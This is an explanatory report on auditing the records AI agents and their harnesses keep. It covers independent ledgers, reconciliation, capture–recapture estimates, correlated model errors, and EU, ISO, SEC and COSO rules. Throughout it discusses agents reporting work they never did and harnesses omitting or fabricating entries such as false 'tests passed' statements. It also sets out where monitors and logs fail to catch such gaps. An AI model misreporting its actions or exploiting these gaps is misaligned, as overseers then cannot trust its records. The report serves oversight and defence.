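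One authenticated violation is enough to contradict a claim that no violations occurred, even if many other records have disappeared. Supporting the claim takes much more evidence, because it requires independent records that would have shown any violation.

The proof assumes that the agent may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them. The studies of coding sessions found that agents do report work they never did. Allowing for invented actions only increases the number of histories that could have produced the same log, so the log still cannot support the claim. The assumption about independent writers matters more in practice, because a faulty mail server would undermine every verdict that relies on its records.

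### A firm that says a person approves every email

The same paper works through an invented case. A firm's AI agent reads a folder of documents, summarises them and emails them to people. The firm says "a person approves every external email". An auditor can't check this claim as it stands, because it specifies no policy, period or records.

The paper therefore replaces the firm's claim with a narrower one, which is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires a grant, which is a permission issued by the firm's authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email went out. The new claim doesn't cover emails without attachments, and it allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once.

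Three records bear on the claim, each with a different writer.

| Record | Writer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The agent | Emails it reports sending, with any grant or confirmation |
| Grant log | The authorisation server | Who approved which attachment, for which recipient, and when |
| Delivery log | The mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass | Recipient, time and a hash of each attachment |

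All three records match for one email on 4 March. The server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the email at 10:02:15 to the same recipient with a matching attachment. That email complied, but the auditor would have to check every other delivery in March the same way before calling the claim supported.

On 6 March the agent emailed an attachment to a press address. The agent's log has a confirmation from its chat interface, under a user's account, but no reference to a grant. The gateway logged the delivery. The server's log is complete for the period and contains no grant covering the email, which contradicts the claim for the whole month.

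The agent log also lists no grant for another email, but a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour. The verdict is "undecidable", because the person may have approved a grant that no longer appears anywhere. The auditor should report the lost log as a failure of record-keeping, not as a breach of P-7.

In the last example, the agent log has valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain, but it lists three emails while the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it does not log, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Comparing the records reveals the gap but not which of these caused it. The gateway would also have to record which program connected to it for a reviewer to determine who sent the email.

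Auditors distinguish between occurrence, meaning that recorded events happened, and completeness, meaning that all the events that happened were recorded. Checking each entry in the agent log against the gateway's log tests occurrence, and checking each entry in the gateway's log against the agent log tests completeness. An auditor who checked only that each of the three logged emails had reached its recipient would have found nothing wrong.

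The case shows how to apply the rules but provides no measurements, and nobody has yet tested the method on real records. The paper suggests doing so by planting known violations, deleting some of the records, and counting the correct and incorrect verdicts, including correct verdicts of "undecidable".

### Confirmations and grants

The agent's own interface wrote the entry recording a click on "confirm" before the email of 6 March. Somebody may well have clicked, but the same software could have written the entry without a click. An auditor would read the same line in both cases, so the proof about identical records applies here too.

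The agent cannot write to the grant log. Each grant also specifies the recipient and the attachment, so approval of one document can't be used as approval of another. The gateway could also check for a grant before delivering each email, which would stop a violation instead of recording it.

A draft internet standard for identifying and authorising AI agents makes the same distinction. The paper quotes the draft as stating that local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". An early version, *AI-Auth* (2026), requires systems to use information about the person an agent acts for when authorising the agent's actions, and to record that information in audit trails.

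Asking for approval of every single email may encourage people to approve without reading, which is why P-7 permits batches.

A grant log records permissions but not what happened next. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a program that decides whether an AI agent may make each tool call and saves every decision before it answers. Shaw crashed, froze or disconnected parts of the system in 70 runs totaling 155,946 requests, and compared the program's hash chain with the clients' own record of the answers they had received. The chain contained every answer that a client received, but it also contained 287 decisions that never reached a client and 4,548 that arrived after the client's two-second deadline. An auditor who treated every "allowed" entry as a completed action could therefore have counted actions that never took place.

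Shaw also ran a weaker version, in which the database confirmed entries before saving them to disk. In five runs, crashes erased seven decisions that clients had already received, and every chain still verified. Only the comparison with the clients' record exposed the loss. The tests show that a log can lose true entries and still pass its integrity check, but they all ran on one laptop, so they provide little evidence of how often such losses occur elsewhere.

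### Sixteen frameworks with one writer each

The harness that runs a coding agent usually writes the only record of the run. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the value of adding a second writer. The title comes from the courtroom rule against relying on what a party says about its own conduct.

They first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None kept one. Thirteen had nothing similar, and the other three kept an append-only log that the framework itself wrote. One of those three also added a checksum of its own entries.

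A language model did the reading and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from another developer repeated the work, also found no such record, and agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts. Human annotators checked a sample of verdicts about other properties, but none about this one. The audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) found that even basic protection was rare. Only two of the approaches it surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. It grades integrity on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. These levels don't measure completeness, so a log at the top level could still be missing half the events.

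Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, an open-source coding assistant, and made it write false records while it worked. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a statement that the tests had passed, which the model never made. All 28 records passed the hash chain's check.

They also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time, such as a command to run or a file to edit. When the model sent several calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but it saved neither the reply nor the refusal. It handled calls with an unsupported argument the same way. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, 37 of 412 tool calls (9 per cent) were missing from the records, and 19 of 28 runs had at least one gap. Each record still looked complete and orderly. The example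 office loses closed windows in much the same way.

The checks found misleading gaps or labels in 4 of 28 SWE-agent records with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. The harness was the same each time, so an office could make its record less complete by changing only the model that gives the advice.

Across the study's five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of these came from SWE-agent. A reader could not tell from a record alone whether it was one of the 33.

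### What readers notice

An attentive reader might be able to spot a false record without outside evidence. To test this, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on 14 coding tasks, twice each, and gave the 140 records to three models. They also gave the models the failing test from before the run and the code changes at the end, neither of which the harness had written.

The records helped the models name the fault that the agent had worked on. With them, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 91 per cent of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74 per cent. None succeeded in more than 17 per cent when given only the final code.

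The readers were much worse at judging what their answers were based on. Each had to quote its evidence and say whether anything beyond the agent's own words supported it. Claude reported such support for 87 per cent of its quotations, but a mechanical rule that traced each passage to its author found it for 69 per cent. The figures were 94 and 48 per cent for DeepSeek, and 96 and 41 per cent for Gemini. The rule was lenient because it counted tool output as support, even though the harness had filed that output.

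Next, the researchers took 115 records and made a copy of each in which they removed, changed or added one entry. A reader saw one copy at a time. Twenty people judged the same copies, with three people judging each copy and the majority deciding.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.7% | 5.2% | 43.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 41.7% | 43.5 points |
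| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.7% | 20.0% | 28.7 points |
| Human panel | 36.5% | 9.6% | 26.9 points |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but only because it flagged so many records. If 100 of 1,000 records were altered, then at these rates Claude would flag 49 of them and 47 unaltered records, so about half its flags would be correct. Gemini would flag 85 altered records and 375 unaltered ones, so an auditor would spend most of their time checking unaltered records.

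Before using these alterations, the researchers checked that a strong model could not reliably pick out the altered copy when given both copies side by side. Readers would presumably notice clumsier changes more often.

Omissions were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude rejected seven of the 14 aider records with a missing reply, but also five of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected eight of the 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude rejected all 14 records with the invented statement about tests. DeepSeek rejected 11 of those, the same number as it rejected among the 14 honest records.

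Readers did not name the fault more often when they also had an independent account of the run. Their success rates on the 140 runs changed by about two points at most. Nobody asked them to use both accounts to look for alterations, and they might have done better at that. Dai and colleagues used an ordinary program to compare the accounts instead.

### A ledger outside the harness

A harness has to call the model and act on the computer, so the researchers put the second writer, a separate program, at those two points. It logged every request to the model, every reply, every process that started and every file that changed. In the first runs a harness could have added false entries to this log, although none did. In the later runs the researchers blocked this, and the harness could reach the model only through the logging program.

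The comparison splits the record and the ledger into units, such as one piece of the model's text or one tool call. With *R* for the units in the harness's record and *L* for those in the ledger,

omissions = units in *L* but not in *R*
fabrications and rewrites = units in *R* but not in *L*

Dai and colleagues use the term "reverse check" for the search for units missing from the ledger. Some differences are harmless, because a harness may add its own messages. Each record format therefore needs a rule, 15 to 26 lines of code long, for splitting it into units, and some formats need a short list of exemptions.

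The tests became gradually more like a real audit.

| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Aider writing falsely as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Records on which the researchers developed the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| New records, with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, later 1 |
| New records, with GPT-5.5 and all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
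| Two more harnesses, with GPT-5.5 and the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

In the second test the program could compare each altered copy with its original, which an auditor could never do. From the third test on, it read one unfamiliar record at a time and reported 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 fabrications.

In the third test, with only the exemptions named beforehand, the reverse check falsely flagged 37 of the 115 clean records (32 per cent), most for the same harmless reason. After the researchers had read the records and extended the list of exemptions, it flagged one. The lower figure is too favourable, because they had partly fitted the exemptions to the records they were testing.

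For the GPT-5.5 runs, they therefore fixed every rule and exemption before any record existed. The two checks reported all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. The reverse check flagged none of the 84 clean records. In 15 of them, the search for omissions reported SWE-agent's missing tool calls, which really were missing.

Finding no false alarms in 84 records does not rule out a small false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 3.5 per cent, the chance of seeing none in 84 independent records would still be about 5 per cent (0.965⁸⁴). An office with 1,000 records a month could therefore still face up to 35 false alarms a month. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than this calculation suggests, because the 84 runs repeated the same 14 tasks.

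A check that never raised an alarm would also score zero, so the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a different task, and the check flagged all 199.

The result for the two extra harnesses depends on a correction. The researchers' preregistered scoring script misread one harness's database and credited the check with detecting three of eight omissions. They later decoded the database properly and counted all eight. Without that correction, the total would be 47 of 56.

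### Limits and costs of the ledger

A second writer can repeat a false entry if it gets its information from the first. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed a failed test into a passed one before the result reached either the model or the record. The model traffic log then contained the false result too, but the process log held the test program's exit code, which showed the failure. Comparing exit codes with the record caught the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no alarm in 14 honest runs.

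The ledger also protects against the harness, but not against the operator who runs the ledger. To check the operator, an auditor needs a copy that the operator can't change. OpenAI had stored all 708 model calls from the first three harnesses, and every copy matched the ledger. For the two harnesses added later, OpenAI returned copies of only about 73 per cent of the calls, so an auditor has to trust the operator for the rest.

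The ledger needs to hold only about 1.08 times as much data as the record it checks. In practice it took up 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the software kept every version. Logging delayed each model call by about a thousandth of a second.

The evidence comes from five harnesses, coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and a single operator. It also contains no human decisions, because the researchers answered every request for confirmation in advance.

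### Events missing from both records

Reconciliation finds what one record has and the other lacks. It can't list events that both have missed, but it can sometimes help to estimate their number. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If *a* events appear only in one record, *b* only in the other and *c* in both, then

events in neither record ≈ *a* × *b* / *c*

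Suppose one record contains 900 of the example office's responses and another contains 800, with 720 in both. Then *a* is 180, *b* is 80, and the estimated number of responses missing from both records is 180 × 80 / 720 = 20. Adding these to the 980 responses in at least one record gives an estimated total of 1,000.

The formula assumes that the two records miss events independently. If a network failure keeps 100 responses out of both records, and each is otherwise complete, *a* and *b* are both zero. The formula then gives zero missing events, although 100 are missing.

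Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this with replayed sessions of AI agents. In the main experiment, Theodoro repeatedly shut down both of the relays that carried the logs simultaneously. With those two logs alone, the estimate's 95 per cent interval contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of what had changed by the end raised this to 269. The outages did not affect that record because it did not pass through the relays.

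Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults. Counting them all as failures gives 269 successes in 300 runs, slightly below the 90 per cent target. The experiment also used one test system and replayed the same sessions in many runs.

When the estimate was wrong, nothing in its output gave a warning. Somebody therefore has to check the design of the records beforehand, and Theodoro gives six conditions:

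- No trustworthy counter of all events is available. If there is one, it is simpler to read the counter.
- Exact identifiers link the entries in different records.
- At least two logs list every action by every route, and neither loses whole batches at once.
- One record is of a different kind, such as the final state of the files.
- Events that the logs lose together are as visible in that record as other events.
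- The margin of error allows for losses in blocks.

The example office can avoid most of this if its case-management software, and not the advising system, numbers every recommendation.

### Second writers for human responses

The experiments did not test people's responses, so applying these results to them is an extrapolation. A caseworker's decision is harder to observe than a call to a model, and the detection rates for coding agents may not apply. The proof about identical records still applies, because it does not depend on who or what acts.

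A second writer could sit in four places in the example office.

| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The interface | Drafts shown, clicks, copied text, closed windows | Corrections in another program |
| The authorisation server | Who approved which letter, for whom, and when | Refusals, ignored drafts and reasons |
| The gateway through which letters leave | The final text, the recipient and the time | Drafts that led to no letter, and who decided |
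| The caseworker's own sign-off | The decision and the reason | Anything the caseworker forgets or enters carelessly |

Only the interface can detect when somebody closes a window without answering. The program that records this should belong to the office, for example as part of its case-management software. If the advising system's web page sends each click to two logs, a fault in that page can remove the same click from both. That would recreate the conditions of Theodoro's experiment with two logs that fail together.

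An authorisation server would replace the click on "accept" with a grant for a particular letter and recipient. This makes sense for letters with serious consequences, such as the end of someone's benefits. The office would learn little about refusals from these grants, because neither a refused draft nor an unopened one produces a grant.

The gateway is the best place to find the 60 drafts that caseworkers accepted and then corrected elsewhere, since it handles the text that the recipient gets. A plain hash of the letter would be too sensitive, because an added date or letterhead would make an accepted draft look edited. The office would need to compare the body text instead, using a list of harmless differences. It should agree on that list before it sees the results, for the same reason that Dai and colleagues fixed their exemptions in advance.

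The second writer could also be outside the office. Figuera proposes that the service an AI agent calls should sign a receipt for each request, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. If the office files documents with a court, the court's system could issue these receipts, and the court has no stake in the office's acceptance rate. But a service issues a receipt only when it receives a request, so refusals would again leave no trace. Figuera also acknowledges that those who run a service could collude with the operator, and that they currently have no reason to issue receipts.

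The sign-off is the only one of the four that contains the caseworker's own reason, so it should go to a store that the advising system cannot write to. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance that systems should create a record when the event happens, not reconstruct it at the end of the work. A caseworker who signs off nine refusals as they occur doesn't have to recall them from memory if the log later lists only four.

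At 20 seconds each, signing off 1,000 responses would take more than five and a half hours a month. Signing off only the 100 refusals would take about 33 minutes. Losing refusals from the record would make the system look better than losing any other kind of response. A hurried caseworker may still pick any reason to get past the form, as the doctors who overrode drug alerts sometimes seem to have done.

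None of the four writers can record whether the caseworker read or understood the draft. Nor can they record a correction made by telephone, or advice that a caseworker read on the screen and followed later without reopening the draft. A second record also increases staff monitoring. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs and limiting access and retention. To check an acceptance rate, the office needs the identifier, the response and the body text, but not every pause in a caseworker's typing.

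### Reconciling a month of responses

Suppose the monthly report claims that caseworkers accepted 76 per cent of March's recommendations. Before anyone can check that figure, the office has to define what it counts. It might count a recommendation as accepted if the letter was sent with the same body text as the draft, and include all 1,000 recommendations that the case-management software numbered.

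The three verdicts need adapting, because they were meant for claims about every action, and one exception does not contradict a percentage. A range works better. With *N* recommendations issued, *c* acceptances that the second record confirms and *u* cases that it cannot settle, the true rate *a* must satisfy

*c*/*N* ≤ *a* ≤ (*c* + *u*)/*N*

If the gateway's record shows 690 confirmed acceptances and 20 cases remain unsettled, the true rate is between 69 and 71 per cent, which contradicts the reported 76 per cent. The record would support a report of "at least 69 per cent", but it could not confirm or rule out exactly 70 per cent. This assumes that the gateway's record is accurate and that somebody has matched the letters to the right drafts.

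A program can then list the individual mismatches in both directions.

| Response record | Second record | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The letter differs from the draft | A later correction, or a harmless change of format |
| No entry | The caseworker closed the window | A refusal, or an interruption |
| Refused | The letter matches the draft | A change of mind, or a false entry |
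| Accepted | No letter | A delay, or delivery by another route |

Like the fourth email in the firm's log, each mismatch has more than one possible explanation. Somebody has to open the case and ask the caseworker, preferably within a few days, while they still remember it. If the office leaves this job to the advising system, it will be reviewing its own record again.

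## How separate the two roles must be, and what the rules require

An office that no longer lets its advising system keep the record can give that job to anything from a new conversation with the same model to an outside auditor. Greater separation usually costs more, and no option prevents every failure.

### Seven degrees of separation

| Who keeps or checks the record | What this removes | What remains |
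|---|---|---|
| The same model in the same conversation | Nothing | Leniency towards its own earlier messages, and its mistaken beliefs |
| The same model in a fresh conversation | Most of that leniency | The same mistaken beliefs, and updates that change advice and record together |
| Another model from the same maker | Faults peculiar to one model | Shared training data, and the maker's interest in a good figure |
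| Another maker's model | That commercial interest, and simultaneous updates | Mistakes that most models make |
| An ordinary program | Miscounting, and judgements that vary between entries | Any mistake in its rule, repeated every time |
| A person in the office | Dependence on what the files contain | Haste, fatigue and too much trust in the system |
| An outside body | The office's own interest in a good figure | Dependence on the evidence that the office supplies |

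A fresh conversation costs almost nothing and avoids most self-attribution bias, but it can't correct a mistaken belief.

An ordinary program will always count 700 acceptances correctly, but it can't determine whether a caseworker deleted a sentence because it was false. A person can phone the caseworker and ask, but can't make a thousand such calls a month.

The table lists recorders from the closest to the most distant, but a more distant recorder is not always better. The program is better than the person at counting. Where the evidence comes from also matters more than how distant its reader is. A short script that reads the office's outgoing letters can find false acceptances that an outside auditor reading the advising system's own log would miss.

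### How often different models make the same mistake

Many offices will be tempted to use another company's model, because it is cheap and sounds independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how independent such models are. They took the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard on the website Hugging Face. For every pair of models they calculated

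agreement on errors = P(same wrong answer | both models are wrong)

Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so two models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. The models actually agreed 60 per cent of the time on average. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well job applicants' CVs matched job descriptions, a task closer to the judgements a recorder makes. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the researchers' own ratings correlated at about 0.65.

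On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on errors only 2.2 percentage points more often. The regression predicts about 13.5 points more agreement if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added 6.6 points and sharing a base architecture another 7.6, while the same rise in accuracy added about five. An office that pairs two companies' best models may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

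Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. Some wrong answers seem plausible to everybody, so random choice is a low baseline. If the answer key contains mistakes, two models that both give the true answer will count as sharing an error, and such cases make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors. In the CV test, an unusual rating by the researchers would make all the models seem to deviate in the same direction.

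Suppose the advising system and a second model each misclassify 80 of the example office's 1,000 responses. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about six. But borderline edits are hard for any model, so assume both are wrong on 50. If they choose the same label in 60 per cent of those cases, they give the same wrong label to 30 responses.

| | Responses |
|---|---|
| Only the advising system is wrong | 30 |
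| Only the second model is wrong | 30 |
| Both are wrong, with different labels | 20 |
| Both are wrong, with the same label | 30 |

A person who checked the 80 disagreements from the comparison would find 50 of the advising system's 80 errors. They would miss the other 30, which are among the 920 entries on which the models agree. If the only possible labels were "accepted" and "edited", two wrong labels would always match, and the comparison would miss all 50 errors that the models share. The second model is therefore worst at catching confusions between those two labels, which the office most needs to find because they affect the acceptance rate most.

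Adding more models may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

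*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77. If *n* forecasters have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, their average is as good as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For the three models this comes to about 1.2. For three people with a correlation of 0.2, in the middle of the range that the paper gives for human forecasters, it comes to 2.1. A surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, though, so part of the correlation comes from the questions. The human range also comes from earlier research, on what may have been easier or harder questions.

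Nobody in these studies classified caseworkers' responses, so the office can't take an error rate from them. It can measure its own error rate by having a person label a few hundred responses and counting how often both models give the same wrong label. Kim and colleagues recommend this kind of calibration for each pair of models, because a model judging another's answers marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. It also marks down correct answers to questions it gets wrong itself.

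The results call for caution about some official advice. COSO is a group of five American accounting and auditing bodies whose internal control framework many companies follow. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) lists "multi-model validation" among its checks, which means comparing outputs across independent models or with a deterministic algorithm. Comparing them with an algorithm is sound where an algorithm can do the task. When the comparison is between models, until somebody shows that they are independent, an office can use their disagreements to decide which entries to check but shouldn't treat their agreement as proof.

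### The case for leaving the roles together

An advising system has context that a separate recorder lacks. Suppose a caseworker asks for a shorter letter, receives a second draft and accepts it. The advising system has the information to record this as a refined request. A recorder that receives only the two drafts and the click accepting the second may log the first as rejected, which makes the system look worse than it was.

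The office can also give the separate recorder the conversation, but the recorder would then depend on the advising system or its harness to pass on all of it. It is better if the advising system proposes a label and an explanation, and the recorder stores them beside the raw event, marked as the system's own words. The manager then gets the context without mistaking it for independent evidence.

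Passing data between programs also introduces errors. In one of COSO's examples, a company combines data from several freight carriers. When one carrier changes its format, the fuel surcharges drop out of the cost reports. The company then adds a nightly check that compares the expected and received fields. A combined system avoids this fault but still needs a second record.

Cost is the most practical objection to separation. A draft international standard on AI logging warns that logging adds complexity and expense and can slow an AI system down. The US SEC took a similar point into account when it revised the record-keeping rule for brokers, explaining that one option would let many firms use the systems they already run for business purposes.

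For the example office, storage and computing would cost little, and most of the expense would be people's time. At three minutes each, the 80 disagreements in the earlier calculation would take four hours a month. That may be too much for advice about room bookings, but it is little time to spend on letters that end someone's benefits.

These are good reasons for the advising system to keep a record. They don't justify making it the only one.

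### Compensating controls in small organisations

An office with four staff may have nobody to spare to keep the record separately. Auditors see this problem in most small businesses and accept compensating controls, which reduce the risk of a combined role without splitting it. The 2014 edition of the Green Book calls for managers to design alternative controls when they have too few people to separate duties. For example, the owner of a shop with one bookkeeper may open the bank statement before the bookkeeper sees it.

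COSO's guidance on AI helps to define what counts as a check, though it is not specifically for small organisations. A manager who approves a match between two accounting entries after reading only the AI's output is relying on the AI. Repeating the matching, for every item or for a sample, and documenting the result counts as a check. By this definition, the manager who reads the monthly report is relying on the advising system, even if she reads it carefully.

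One advantage of a small office is that it can sometimes check every recommendation. If the system makes 40 recommendations a month and comparing each with the final letter takes three minutes, a manager can repeat the whole count in two hours without a sampling plan or a second model.

When managers rely on an AI system for a control over financial reporting, COSO expects them to keep evidence of the prompt, the configuration, the model version, the reason for the sample and how they resolved exceptions. It also recommends that whoever configures the system not approve or review its output. Two people are enough for this if one changes the rule for what counts as an edit and the other approves the change and checks the next month's entries.

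In another of COSO's cases, a company used AI to record expected expenses based on past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the system stopped recording the monthly expense. Staff noticed only because they compared the month's totals with what they expected, and the correction continued into the following month. The example office could similarly compare the number of logged recommendations with the number of cases opened. If the log shrinks by 60 entries while the caseload stays level, someone should find out why.

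Compensating controls usually work after the event, so a few wrong letters may already have gone out.

### Staff whose every response is logged

A complete record of how people respond to advice is also a record of how they work. Suppose the example office has 20 caseworkers, who each receive 50 recommendations a month and refuse five on average, but one of them refuses 15. She may be careless or have the hardest cases, and the log doesn't show which.

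If her manager asks her to justify the 15 refusals, her colleagues will probably learn to click "accept" and correct the letter in another program. If they do this with 60 drafts, the log will again show 760 acceptances instead of 700, this time because of the monitoring. This is only a prediction about office behaviour, but it gives managers who want an accurate record their own reason to protect staff.

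A complete log needs an entry for every recommendation, but it does not have to show managers which caseworker handled each one. The office can number the recommendations, replace names with codes and leave the key to the codes with someone outside the line of management, who uses it only to resolve a mismatch. Each caseworker can still receive a list of their own responses. Managers can see totals for the team, and the office can delete the time taken after its checks. Codes offer little protection in a team of three, where everyone knows who handles which cases, so the office needs a rule there against using the log for appraisals.

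Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires an employer to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that this duty covers the use of the system but doesn't specifically require the employer to explain what the log will hold about each worker or to get their consent. Data-protection law still applies, and the Act lets member states protect workers more strongly.

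### Who answers for the figure

Splitting the work can leave nobody in charge of the result. Suppose one company supplies the advising system, another runs the mail gateway, and the office's IT department maintains the case-management software. In March the advising system reports 760 acceptances, but the gateway's data support only 700. Each supplier can truthfully say that its product worked as designed, and the manager may assume that IT is investigating the discrepancy. Barings had similar confusion about who supervised Leeson.

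Someone therefore has to be responsible for the two records and for comparing them. COSO recommends that each AI tool have a named owner, with the authority to make changes and accountability for the outcome, and a table of responsibilities for items such as prompts and data sources. In the example office, the owner should be able to order a correction to either record and ideally should not be the person who argued for buying the system.

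The AI Act divides responsibility among organisations. Article 17 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, to set out the responsibilities of its management and staff. Article 26 requires the deployer, which uses the system, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article names anyone to resolve a conflict between two records.

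### The EU AI Act

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after sale and monitor its operation. Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep these logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, but only if the logs are under their control. An office may therefore comply without holding a copy if the vendor hosts the system and keeps the log.

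Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to disregard or reverse its output, and that the design help them stay aware of automation bias. But Article 12 doesn't expressly require the log to show when they disregarded the output, so a log could meet that article's general terms and still leave those decisions out.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example from camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, and the log must identify them. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. The rule separates giving advice from confirming it, but the system that gives the advice may still write the log entry that names the two people.

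None of the four articles applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027.

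### The international logging standard

ISO/IEC 24970 is meant to supply the technical detail that Article 12 leaves out. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had just reached its final draft. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, was at the public enquiry stage, and neither was finished.

The earlier draft, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* of November 2025, gives a "user override event" as an example of something a log may contain. It requires logging functions to represent events accurately, and technical documentation to justify which events the system logs and describe what happens when the log runs out of memory. It also directs organisations to protect information in a way that accounts for different people's purposes. That supports not using a log in staff appraisals when it is meant for checking AI.

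The draft defines a logging component as either part of the AI system or an external system that interacts with it. A developer can therefore place the recorder inside or outside the advising system and still meet the definition. Entries may come from users, outside observers or other software.

### The SEC's rule for brokers

Rule 17a-4 governs the records of American broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or themselves. It used to require electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. The amendments in the SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), which firms have had to follow since May 2023, let them use a system with an audit trail instead. That system must be able to recreate an original record after someone changes or deletes it. The trail includes the date and time of each action and, if applicable, the identity of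 the individual responsible.

If the example office's system tried to change an entry from "refused" to "accepted", unalterable storage would prevent it from overwriting the original, and an audit trail would keep the original alongside the change. Neither method would reveal that an entry was false from the start, and nor would a hash chain.

The rule also guarantees regulators access to the records. FINRA's *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022), a chart by the brokerage industry's self-regulator, explains that firms with only electronic records previously needed an independent third party to promise to give regulators the records if the firm failed to. Firms can now instead name an executive officer, who may appoint up to two employees as substitutes and up to three specialists to help. The SEC had proposed abolishing the third-party arrangement but kept it as an option.

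Even a firm that chooses the third party writes its own records, because that party only needs access to them. The named officer is still a useful model for the example office, because a regulator who can't obtain a record knows whom to ask. The rule could change again, as Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* reports that possible amendments to brokers' record-keeping duties are on the agency's agenda.

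### Australian and COSO guidance

Statement 4 of the Australian government's AI technical standard requires government agencies to provide "end-to-end auditability", so that people inside and outside an agency can trace an AI system's decisions. This "may include" a log, which can record changes to the system, who made them, on what authority and why. The standard mentions independence and conflicts of interest for AI auditors, but not for whoever writes the log.

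COSO recommends logging prompts, outputs, model versions and settings where AI affects high-impact areas. It also separates configuration from review. This is the closest of these provisions to the bookkeepers' rule, but it divides duties between people and doesn't specify which program should write the log. The guidance isn't binding either. KPMG (2026) distinguishes it from COSO's frameworks, which go through a formal process and set authoritative expectations.

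### Which rules require an independent writer

| Rule | Is a log required? | Who may write it? | What must be separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems | The system itself | Two people's checks of a biometric match |
| ISO/IEC 24970, 2025 draft | Yes, for those who adopt it | A component inside or outside the system | The draft's definition leaves this open |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Yes, as an audit trail, unless storage is unalterable | The firm | Nothing, though an outsider may guarantee access |
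| Australian standard | Auditability is, and a log is one listed means | Not specified | The auditor |
| COSO guidance | Recommended for significant uses | Not specified | Configuration and review |

None of these provisions requires the record's writer to be independent of the system. California's SB 524 requires the AI's first draft to be kept, and the UN driving rules list the events the recorder must log, but neither requires an independent writer. The SEC's custody rule comes closest, because it generally has the custodian send account statements directly to the client.

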